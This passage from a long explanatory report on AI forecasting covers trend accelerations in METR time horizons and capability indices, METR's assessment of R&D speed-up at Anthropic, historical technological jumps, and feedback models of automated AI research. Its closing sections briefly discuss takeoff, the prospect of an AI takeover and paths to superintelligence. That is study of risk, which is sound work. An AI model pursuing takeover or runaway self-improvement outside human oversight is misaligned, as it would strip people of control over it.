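Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, built from a coding test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not trained models for those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

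Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate because several accelerating curves predicted about equally well. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in the index's slope to April 2024, after which the slope was 90% steeper, and the change in the slope of METR's time horizon to October 2024, after which it was 40% steeper.

### Why an S-curve passes the same tests

None of Epoch AI's eight curves levels off. Including an S-curve, which does level off, would probably have made little difference, because its early part is almost identical to an exponential.

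In the standard S-curve, the logistic, the growth rate is r × (1 − h/K), where h is the current level, K is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate. The growth rate has fallen by 1% when the curve reaches 1% of its ceiling, and by 10% when it reaches 10%. At that point the curve is only 0.15 doublings behind the exponential it started on. It doesn't fall a full doubling behind until it reaches half its ceiling.

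METR's intervals for single models are much wider than these early gaps. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, or about one doubling on either side of the estimate. So if progress were logistic, a forecaster would struggle to notice the slowdown until the horizon was near half its ceiling. With an initial doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon takes about 11 months to grow from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it. A good exponential fit today therefore rules out a ceiling just above the current horizon, but not one several doublings higher.

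### A break date chosen after the fact

Ordinary significance tests assume that the analyst picked the break date before looking at the data. In practice, people notice a bend and then test it. If ten candidate dates each had an independent 5% chance of looking like a break by luck, the chance that at least one would is about 40%. The real chance is somewhat lower because neighbouring dates share most of their data.

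On Anthropic's index, AECI, the estimated change in slope depends heavily on the break date. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above its earlier models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's own estimates for two break dates. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The later date leaves only two months of data after the break, so a single strong model determines the slope.

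Opus 4.7, the next release, scored only about one point above the line through eight models up to Opus 4.6, according to an Anthropic finding quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Over eight months of progress in two*. Mythos came from a much larger training run than the Opus models, so its score may partly reflect a one-off gain from size. A one-off gain near the end of a series looks much like a steeper slope, and we can tell them apart only with scores from later models.

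### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The public record leaves out models that a company uses but has not released. METR got access to Anthropic's unreleased models for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study so far of whether a company's progress has sped up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

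Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary of the information it saw, which included benchmark scores for internal models, historical data on training efficiency, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, the amount of code staff produced, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it judged too sensitive.

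METR estimated that Anthropic's progress, as measured by AECI, had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). An estimate in a recent Anthropic model report was lower, at about 1.7, because it didn't include newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

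METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. That range is rightly wider than the statistical interval, which leaves out doubts about the index itself. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two doubts that METR raised. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make normal growth afterwards look like acceleration.

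METR also varied its method, and Bot Mutiny gives a range of results from 1.1 to 2.9, with 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests the lower figure may be due to Anthropic's models being less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, says that almost every version of the analysis still gave a figure of around two.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested instead that Mythos brought a one-off jump because of its size, in which case the remaining points rise only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Rodriguez calls this the strongest objection she has seen. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tried a similar fit on METR's chart, leaving out the smaller Sonnet models, and got a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. dprkay also noticed that two of the internal models share dates with public ones, and took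 them to be versions of the same underlying models. If so, the chart has fewer independent points after the break than it appears to. Both refits still show acceleration, though less than the original estimate.

Anthropic had set a warning threshold of two years of progress in one year, and in August it reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two. Rodriguez says METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers. This estimate is too uncertain to show whether the true speed-up was above or below two, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes only that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

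The published chart may not be the best evidence METR had. Anthropic could redact anything not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap". Rodriguez reports that the redacted evidence made METR take the twofold figure more seriously. Outsiders can't check that, so how much they revise their own estimates depends on how much they trust METR.

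### AI, spending or a late start

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, this estimate implies that without AI's help it would still be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Most of the reasoning behind the 80% is redacted. Some of the public evidence is the timing of the change, since the line steepened around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Anthropic's figures also show that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

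Staff polls gave much larger numbers. People using the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into answering the informal Slack polls and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. The two figures need not conflict. If 55% of the work behind a better model went 12 times as fast and the rest went at its old speed, all the work together would go about twice as fast.

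The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that sceptics take a similar view and point out that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' abilities.

Fast growth in spending doesn't by itself make the slope steeper, though. Suppose every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to an index. A company that multiplies its compute by ten every two years gains a steady five points a year from this source, even as its spending keeps growing. The slope steepens only if tenfold increases start to take less than two years. METR looked for this and said it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

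That answers the simplest version of the argument, but it doesn't account for other inputs. Anthropic could have sped up its hiring, its purchases of training data or the growth in computing power it devotes to experiments. METR saw data on several of these. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. The public report doesn't contain the numbers needed to test this.

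Part of the dispute is also about labels. When a company pays to run thousands of research agents, one side counts the money as spending and the other counts it as AI's contribution. A forecaster can avoid choosing a label by asking what would happen if the budget stopped growing. Better agents would still do more research per dollar, but gains that came only from buying more inputs would fade.

A third explanation requires neither of these. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist separates the public index by company and finds that OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. Each company therefore had one break of about the same size, and Anthropic's might be the same gain from reinforcement learning, a year later.

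This is a serious rival to METR's account because the timing fits both. In late 2025, Claude became a capable coding agent, and Anthropic's reinforcement learning may have reached the scale OpenAI's had reached earlier. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced. That supports the existence of the break but doesn't show what caused it. The new slope should hold steady if nostalgebraist is right, but keep getting steeper as the models improve if AI's own contributions are the main cause.

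The industry's frontier can also speed up even if no individual company does, because a faster-growing company takes the lead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes the same effect in revenue. As Anthropic's share of total revenue rises, the total's growth rate moves toward Anthropic's growth rate of tenfold a year.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

All these series depend on benchmarks, which companies can train for. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, offers a measure from an earlier stage. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, on N tokens of unseen text is

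L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own code, and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI says its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, these losses mean that the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

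OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, and METR fitted a line with a break to all of them except OpenAI's internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The ratio is large mainly because the earlier period was slow. At 0.022 a year, loss falls by less than 0.09 in four years, and the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a year apart, so the fall since February is only about twice as fast as the fall between those two models.

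Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress made in the slow years and exaggerate the break. Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve may be a measurement artefact.

If the break is real, it may have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once. OpenAI's own explanation is similar. It credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation, though it says AI has made meaningful design contributions to the latest models. Imas and Garicano propose the same kind of explanation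 for Anthropic.

If the recent fast progress came from a backlog of research, that boost can happen only once, so the best guide to the future is the average rate over the slow and fast periods together. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to about September 2026, loss fell by an average of 0.04 a year, reaching 0.76. That is roughly a quarter of the recent rate. OpenAI expects new transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.76, loss would reach that range in five or six months at the recent rate, or in about one and a half to two years at the average rate.

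### Extending each series by two years

The next table extends each series at its older and its recent rate. The ECI row uses Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year and its finding that growth had sped up by 90%.

| Series | After two years at the older rate | After two years at the recent rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon, from 27 hours | 290 hours | 2,700 hours |
| ECI, all companies | up 15 points | up 28 points |
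| AECI, Anthropic only | up 31 points | up 58 points |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss, from 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

METR's horizon is the easiest of the four to relate to a job, but METR may run out of long enough tasks before the two years are over. ECI offers a partial check on the horizon trend. If five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, a rise of 14 points a year implies a doubling every 130 days. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to about 1,300 in two years, about half of what the 3.6-month doubling time predicts. ECI is less affected by one company's late start, so this more cautious figure is the better starting point for a forecast about the whole industry.

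Future AECI scores can help settle whether Anthropic's progress made a one-time jump or its slope has changed lastingly. Growth at 1.9 times the old rate would add about 29 points a year, and growth at Ord's 1.4 times would add about 22. Epoch AI's intervals for single models on its own index are around three or four points on either side. If AECI is about as noisy, the two rates would be hard to tell apart within six months but should be distinguishable after a year, provided Anthropic keeps publishing scores for its internal models.

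The pretraining record is the least suitable for a two-year extension. Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss has a floor, but nobody knows where it is, and the 0.45 in the table could lie below it. OpenAI expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models near that floor, so a flattening curve would not prove that AI had stalled. Loss also doesn't measure anything that reinforcement learning adds. But Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's own loss curve, that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss is therefore most useful for predicting the next generation of models, some months before their benchmark scores appear.

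Even if the recent rates all proved temporary, the gains would remain. *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculates that two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave time horizons about ten times longer than doubling every 7 months would. If growth then returned to the 7-month rate, each later milestone would still arrive about two years sooner than under the old trend.

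## Judging whether progress will come in jumps

A trend line gives too late a date for AGI if a jump, or discontinuity, puts AI years ahead of the trend. In 2007, for example, chess programs made slightly more than five years' worth of progress at once, measured at the earlier rate, according to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*.

### Jumps in the history of technology

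To learn how common jumps are, AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of technological changes that might have been discontinuous, many from people on Facebook and Quora. The researchers then looked for data, extended each earlier trend and measured how far the new technology departed from it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives results for 38 trends. Ten events each put at least one measure more than a century ahead of its earlier trend, and these jumps were too clear to blame on noisy data. Five more events caused clear jumps of ten to a hundred years.

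Nuclear weapons are the most famous case of a jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as their weight in TNT. Other jumps were followed by decades without further progress. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but never filled its cargo holds, and by many measures no larger ship was built for forty years.

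About a third of the trends had at least one jump equal to a century of progress. That share is an upper bound for technology in general, because people had suggested these trends for looking sudden. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looks separately at 50 technologies, estimates that about 4 had a jump of that size, and suggests that even this may be too high.

It is hard to turn these counts into a chance for AI because the result depends on whether the rate is measured per year or per new record. In Grace's survey, the rate of jumps equal to a century of earlier progress is about 0.1% a year for each trend, or 1% a decade. The rate per new record is 1.4%, and AI companies set records often. At that rate, eleven record-breaking models, the number METR used in its January 2026 fit, would have a 14% chance of including such a jump.

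Neither figure applies well here, because the survey ignored jumps of less than ten years' progress. At METR's older doubling time of seven months, ten years of progress is 17 doublings, which would raise the time horizon from today's 27 hours to nearly 2,000 work-years. A jump of one or two years would upset most timelines, and nobody has counted how often technologies make jumps of that size.

The survey is more useful as a guide to where jumps happen. Trends in product features, such as ship size, had 4.6 jumps on average, while trends in all other measures had 0.7. One likely reason is that few people were working hard to improve those features, so a single determined engineer could get far ahead. AI companies spend billions on raising the scores that forecasters track, which leaves fewer easy gains to make all at once. The two AI trends in the survey fit this explanation. Chess programs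 improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace, and AlexNet, the 2012 program that started the boom in neural networks, was only a few years ahead of a short trend in image recognition.

Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, are an example. Physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that temperature, the next year a related one worked above 90, and by 1988 the record was about 125. Grace calls the link between jumps and growth rates a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees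 a jump should expect progress to stay fast afterward rather than return to its old rate.

### Reasons to expect a jump near AGI

One argument for a jump is that AI still lacks some simple idea. If intelligence rests on a principle nobody has found, discovering it could bring many abilities at once, and companies could run the new system immediately on chips they already own. Nuclear weapons followed roughly this path. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth building on a huge scale.

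AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused jumps. It also argues that easy copying can't cause a jump by itself. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers in a day, but on each one it replaces a slightly worse audio player. If something else caused a jump in AI, copying would make that jump matter more.

Another argument depends on thresholds. To replace a person completely, a system needs to be good enough at every part of the job, and by the time its weakest skill is good enough, its other skills may be far beyond human. Transatlantic travel had a similar threshold. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average for an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But early planes could not fly that far. By the time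 one crossed without stopping in 1919, planes had been getting faster for 16 years, and it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

AI Impacts answers that new technology can usually take over part of a job while people do the rest, so the change need not come all at once. This argument applies better to office work than to crossing an ocean, where getting halfway is no use. Threshold jumps are also the easiest kind to forecast. Grace points out that anyone who had tracked the speed and range of rockets in the 1950s could have predicted that intercontinental missiles would cut a weapon's delivery time from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Forecasting a similar jump in AI would require measuring its weakest skill separately from the others.

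A third possibility is a change in training that improves many abilities at once. AI Impacts does not list it, but it has since become the most relevant, because reasoning models are a recent example.

AI Impacts concluded that none of the arguments it reviewed raised the chance of a large jump above an "extremely low base rate", though it called the question open. At the time, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. The completed survey found fifteen clear ones, and Grace wrote that jumps were more common than the early results had suggested. The base rate is still low, but "extremely low" is too strong.

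### How steady improvement can look sudden

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and one mistake at any step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task about 12% of the time, because 0.9 to the 20th power is about 0.12. At 95% per step it finishes about 36% of the time, and at 99% about 82%.

| Success at each step | 5-step task | 20-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
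| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An agent tested only on 100-step tasks almost never succeeds until its success rate per step reaches 95%, and then it becomes useful over the next few percentage points. Measuring each step would show ordinary progress throughout. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never repairs one, but real agents sometimes catch their own errors, and their failures cluster on particular tasks, as GPT-5's did on METR's.

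The same arithmetic was central to a dispute about language models in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. They listed dozens of tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. Forecasters could not have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

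Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the sharpness came from the scoring method. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct sum, the model must get every digit right, just as the agent above must get every step right. When the researchers gave partial credit for the same answers, scores rose smoothly. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

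Later work mostly supported them. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, 2024) showed that weaker models' results could predict several of the sudden rises, once the researchers compared models by general ability and not just by size. But Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks models did no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even with smooth scoring. So a few thresholds are real, and many of the other jumps can be predicted with the right measure.

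An accountant needs every digit to be right, so a partly correct answer is no help. A worker whose job consists of long tasks may therefore see AI improve suddenly, even if researchers see a smooth curve.

### Reasoning models, coding agents and Mythos

The training that produced reasoning models is the best candidate for a change that improved many abilities together. Between about the start of 2025 and October 2025, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25% (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*). The best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, rose from about 10% to 25% over the same period. These gains came largely without bigger training runs.

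Reasoning models still don't amount to a large jump on METR's chart. The newsletter Understanding AI gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in December 2024. That is a doubling every 6.3 months, about the same rate as the older trend. GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, a doubling every 3.7 months. On this measure, the new method sped up progress but barely changed the level of ability, much as Grace's pattern would suggest. Epoch AI's broader tests showed a change in both.

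Scores on the ARC puzzles, which involve working out the rule behind a few coloured grids, rose much more abruptly. On the original version, language models took four years to get from 0% (GPT-3 in 2020) to 5% (GPT-4o in 2024). OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% in December 2024. At the earlier rate of 1.25 points a year, that 71-point gain would have taken 57 years. The ARC Prize Foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and ordinary language models again scored 0%. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on it.

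The figure of 57 years comes mostly from how the puzzles are scored. A puzzle counts as solved only if every square of the answer is right, so a model can improve a lot while its score stays near zero. METR's time horizon shows no jump nearly that large over the same months. Still, a forecaster who had extended the old scores would have missed the rise on the original puzzles, which came with a new way of training. A benchmark score stuck near zero is therefore poor evidence that AI will remain bad at the task.

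Programmers' opinion of coding agents changed almost as fast. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, dismissed AI agents' work as slop and thought AGI was a decade away, as Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C*. In December, after trying newer agents, he compared their effect on his profession to a magnitude 9 earthquake. The podcaster Rob Wiblin attributed the change to Claude Opus 4.5, which tens of thousands of programmers tried that month.

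METR's measurements don't show a jump with Opus 4.5. On METR's revised tasks, its time horizon was about 50% longer than that of GPT-5, which had come out three and a half months earlier. At the trend rate since 2023, it would have been nearly 80% longer. The estimates for single models are too uncertain to show that Opus 4.5 was below the trend, but they give no reason to think it was far above it.

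A small gain in an agent's reliability can change whether a programmer uses it. Suppose an agent saves an hour when it succeeds and wastes half an hour when it fails, so it saves time on average if it succeeds more than a third of the time. On a 20-step task, an agent that gets 94% of steps right succeeds 29% of the time and wastes about 4 minutes per attempt on average. At 96%, it succeeds 44% of the time and saves about 10 minutes. Programmers with similar work would start saving time with the agent at about the same point, and they would tell each other about it.

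Use of the agents rose quickly afterwards. Anthropic found that the share of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Experience with the agents also changed forecasts in a way that trend lines don't show. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At the recent growth rate, models would reach the lower target about six months sooner, whether or not any model's time horizon has jumped.

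Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, is a stronger candidate for a jump. Todd estimates that it represented about 6 months of progress in 2.2 months. In Anthropic's own fit, it was 5.8 points above a trend line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead. METR had too few long tasks to determine whether it was a jump, as The Decoder reported in *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

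Even if the estimate is right, a jump of four or five months is tiny compared with those in Grace's survey. It may also have been unusual only for Anthropic. Forecasting AI Futures guesses that training Mythos took about 10²⁷ calculations, which is roughly what Epoch AI's long-run trend for the largest training runs predicts.

Judging by public models alone, Mythos could be a single step on an otherwise unchanged trend. Mowshowitz says METR's chart of Anthropic's unreleased models rules this out, because those models keep improving faster than the old trend. He is right, but a smaller step followed by a moderately steeper slope still fits, as Ord's analysis showed. Outsiders see only the models that companies release, so some apparent jumps are just gaps in the public record.

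### Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff

The best-known debate about jumps concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Paul Christiano, who co-invented the training method behind modern chatbots, expected a gradual takeoff, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected a sudden one.

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* made the dispute measurable by defining takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The word "slow" is misleading, because a four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, about six times the recent rate. If each doubling then took half as long as the one before, the four-year, two-year and one-year doublings would take seven years in total and leave the world economy eight times as large.

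His main reason was that competition would lead somebody to build a slightly weaker AI before anyone built an extremely powerful one, and the weaker system would already be valuable enough to transform the economy. Yudkowsky countered that in human evolution, fairly small changes to an ape's brain led to cities and spacecraft. He also doubted that economic changes would provide much warning, partly because he expected regulation to keep AI out of many industries until very late.

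AI Impacts also responds to the evolutionary argument. It says that evolution wasn't selecting for the things people turned out to be good at, whereas AI companies are trying directly to build systems that can do human work, so they should find the intermediate stages that evolution skipped. It adds that human success may owe more to language and shared knowledge than to better individual brains. These are good reasons to doubt the analogy, but they don't show that AI will develop smoothly.

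In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result went against Christiano because progress was faster than he expected, but one result with odds of two to one is weak evidence about takeoff.

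Overall progress since then has been fairly smooth, which favours him. People on Yudkowsky's side reply that they expected sudden change only once AI could do AI research by itself, so smooth progress before that point doesn't test their view. The reply is fair, but it means years of evidence have done little to settle the dispute.

By November 2026 Christiano was warning that very rapid progress might be close. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes him as giving "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development does not slow. In 2023 Christiano had put the chance of an AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures all of a star's energy output, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He now says his most obvious mistake was expecting slower progress.

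METR's report on Anthropic and AI's results in mathematics and computer science changed his mind in the autumn of 2026. In a lecture that BetaKit covered in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but said companies are investing far more in automating it.

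The threshold effect probably explains much of October's mathematical results. OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling for years before it reached the level at which the company says its models began producing groundbreaking proofs. Mathematics also suits an unreliable system unusually well, because a computer can easily check a finished proof and discard a thousand failed attempts, whereas a failed machine learning experiment still uses up computing power. October's results therefore support Christiano's claim that research output can surge without a jump in the underlying models, but they are weaker evidence that AI research would surge by as much.

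His probabilities are personal judgements. In Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he says that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events can give the probability of his main concern, an AI takeover. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people in AI safety think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

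The one-year scenario is also hard to classify under his old definition. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and quickly remade the economy, takeoff would count as fast, because world output wouldn't have had time to complete a four-year doubling first. It could still count as slow if factories, laws and habits delayed the economic effects for several years. AI's abilities can therefore improve gradually even when takeoff is fast by the economic measure.

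Mowshowitz's summary of the interview also raises the possibility of ten years of AI progress in one year. That would not require a jump. Suppose AI is already improving at twice its old pace, and the pace itself doubles every 3.1 months. After a year, the pace is 29 times the old one and AI has made ten years of progress at the old pace, but on the last day it advances by about a month of such progress. If a company released a model every two months, its last model of the year would be almost four years ahead of the previous one, and the public would call it a jump. On Anthropic's index, however, the pace has taken about a year to double.

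## Projecting beyond the data with feedback and bottlenecks

A fitted line assumes that whatever has been driving AI progress will keep growing as before. This was reasonable while people did nearly all AI research. Once AI does a noticeable share of it, each better model speeds up work on the next, so the rate of progress depends on how capable AI already is. A line also ignores limits on research inputs such as computing power, which companies can't quadruple every year for long. To project more than a year or two past the data, forecasters model the causes of progress, and their dates depend on a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

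### When research speeds up research

Many of these models adapt an equation that economists use for growth driven by new ideas. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of ability a company gets from a given quantity of computing power. In a simple version, its growth rate is

g = T × L^a × C^b × S^(−β)

L is research labour, from people and AI together. C is experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. T is research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, which determines how much each experiment is worth. The exponents a and b are below 1 because adding researchers helps little if they have to wait for chips, and adding chips helps little without good ideas to test. The last term makes progress harder as the easy ideas run out. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

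If taste, labour and compute all stay fixed, growth slows. If their combined effect grows at a constant rate n, g settles at n/β. AI companies have probably been in roughly this second situation for years, hiring people and buying chips fast enough to offset the rising difficulty.

When AI systems do AI research, progress feeds back on itself, because better models do better research. Suppose each doubling of efficiency multiplies research effort by 2^m. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(m − β), so growth speeds up if m is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. The table starts from a doubling time of 7 months, close to the tenfold gain every two years that 80,000 Hours estimates, and holds human staff and compute fixed.

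| Strength of feedback | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| m = β + 0.2 | 13% shorter | 41 months |
| m = β | the same | 70 months |
| m = β − 0.2 | 15% longer | 141 months |

Even when m is smaller than β, feedback speeds up progress as long as companies keep adding staff and chips. The growth rate then settles at n/(β − m) instead of n/β. If m is only about 41% of β, AI makes software progress 1.7 times as fast permanently. A company can therefore get a large, lasting speed-up from AI without being close to an explosion. Forecasters can't tell the two cases apart from one measurement of the company's pace. They need to see whether the pace keeps rising after the inputs have stopped accelerating.

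Because of the exponent on labour, making staff faster doesn't speed up progress by the same factor. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress would double if AI made each researcher about 5 times as fast, and estimates that the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8 times. If only labour changes, these figures imply exponents of 0.43 and 0.33. Anthropic has said that doubling progress would require much more, roughly ten times the productivity gain it was observing. Redwood Research is very sceptical of that, and thinks a 40-fold gain would much more than double progress.

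### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model runs a more detailed version of this equation many times, drawing different parameter values for each run. Each run passes through three stages unless it stalls.

In the model's first stage, AI takes over coding. The model originally extended METR's time horizon to the length its authors thought an Automated Coder would need. By August 2026 they gave more weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. A simplified version uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. A doubling time of 3.6 months, which the group derived from Anthropic staff surveys, would cut that to 15 months.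 Using an uplift of 32, the full model's median for an Automated Coder, would instead raise the 21 months to 25.

Faster coding lets a company set up experiments sooner, but its supply of chips still limits how many it can run. The next stage therefore automates research taste. The model treats a company's taste as the average over its researchers. AI replaces the weakest of them first, which barely raises the average. The average rises faster once AI's taste is better than most people's and everyone starts relying on it. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human.

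After that, human researchers no longer matter, and the outcome depends on how m compares with β. With Lifland's parameters, an early version of the model gave a 38% chance that improving taste alone would outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Some runs go from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, the intelligence explosion fizzles out, and further progress requires more chips. In August the group added a delay, so that a discovery improves the AI researchers only after the company has trained a model that uses it. This made the fastest takeoffs less likely.

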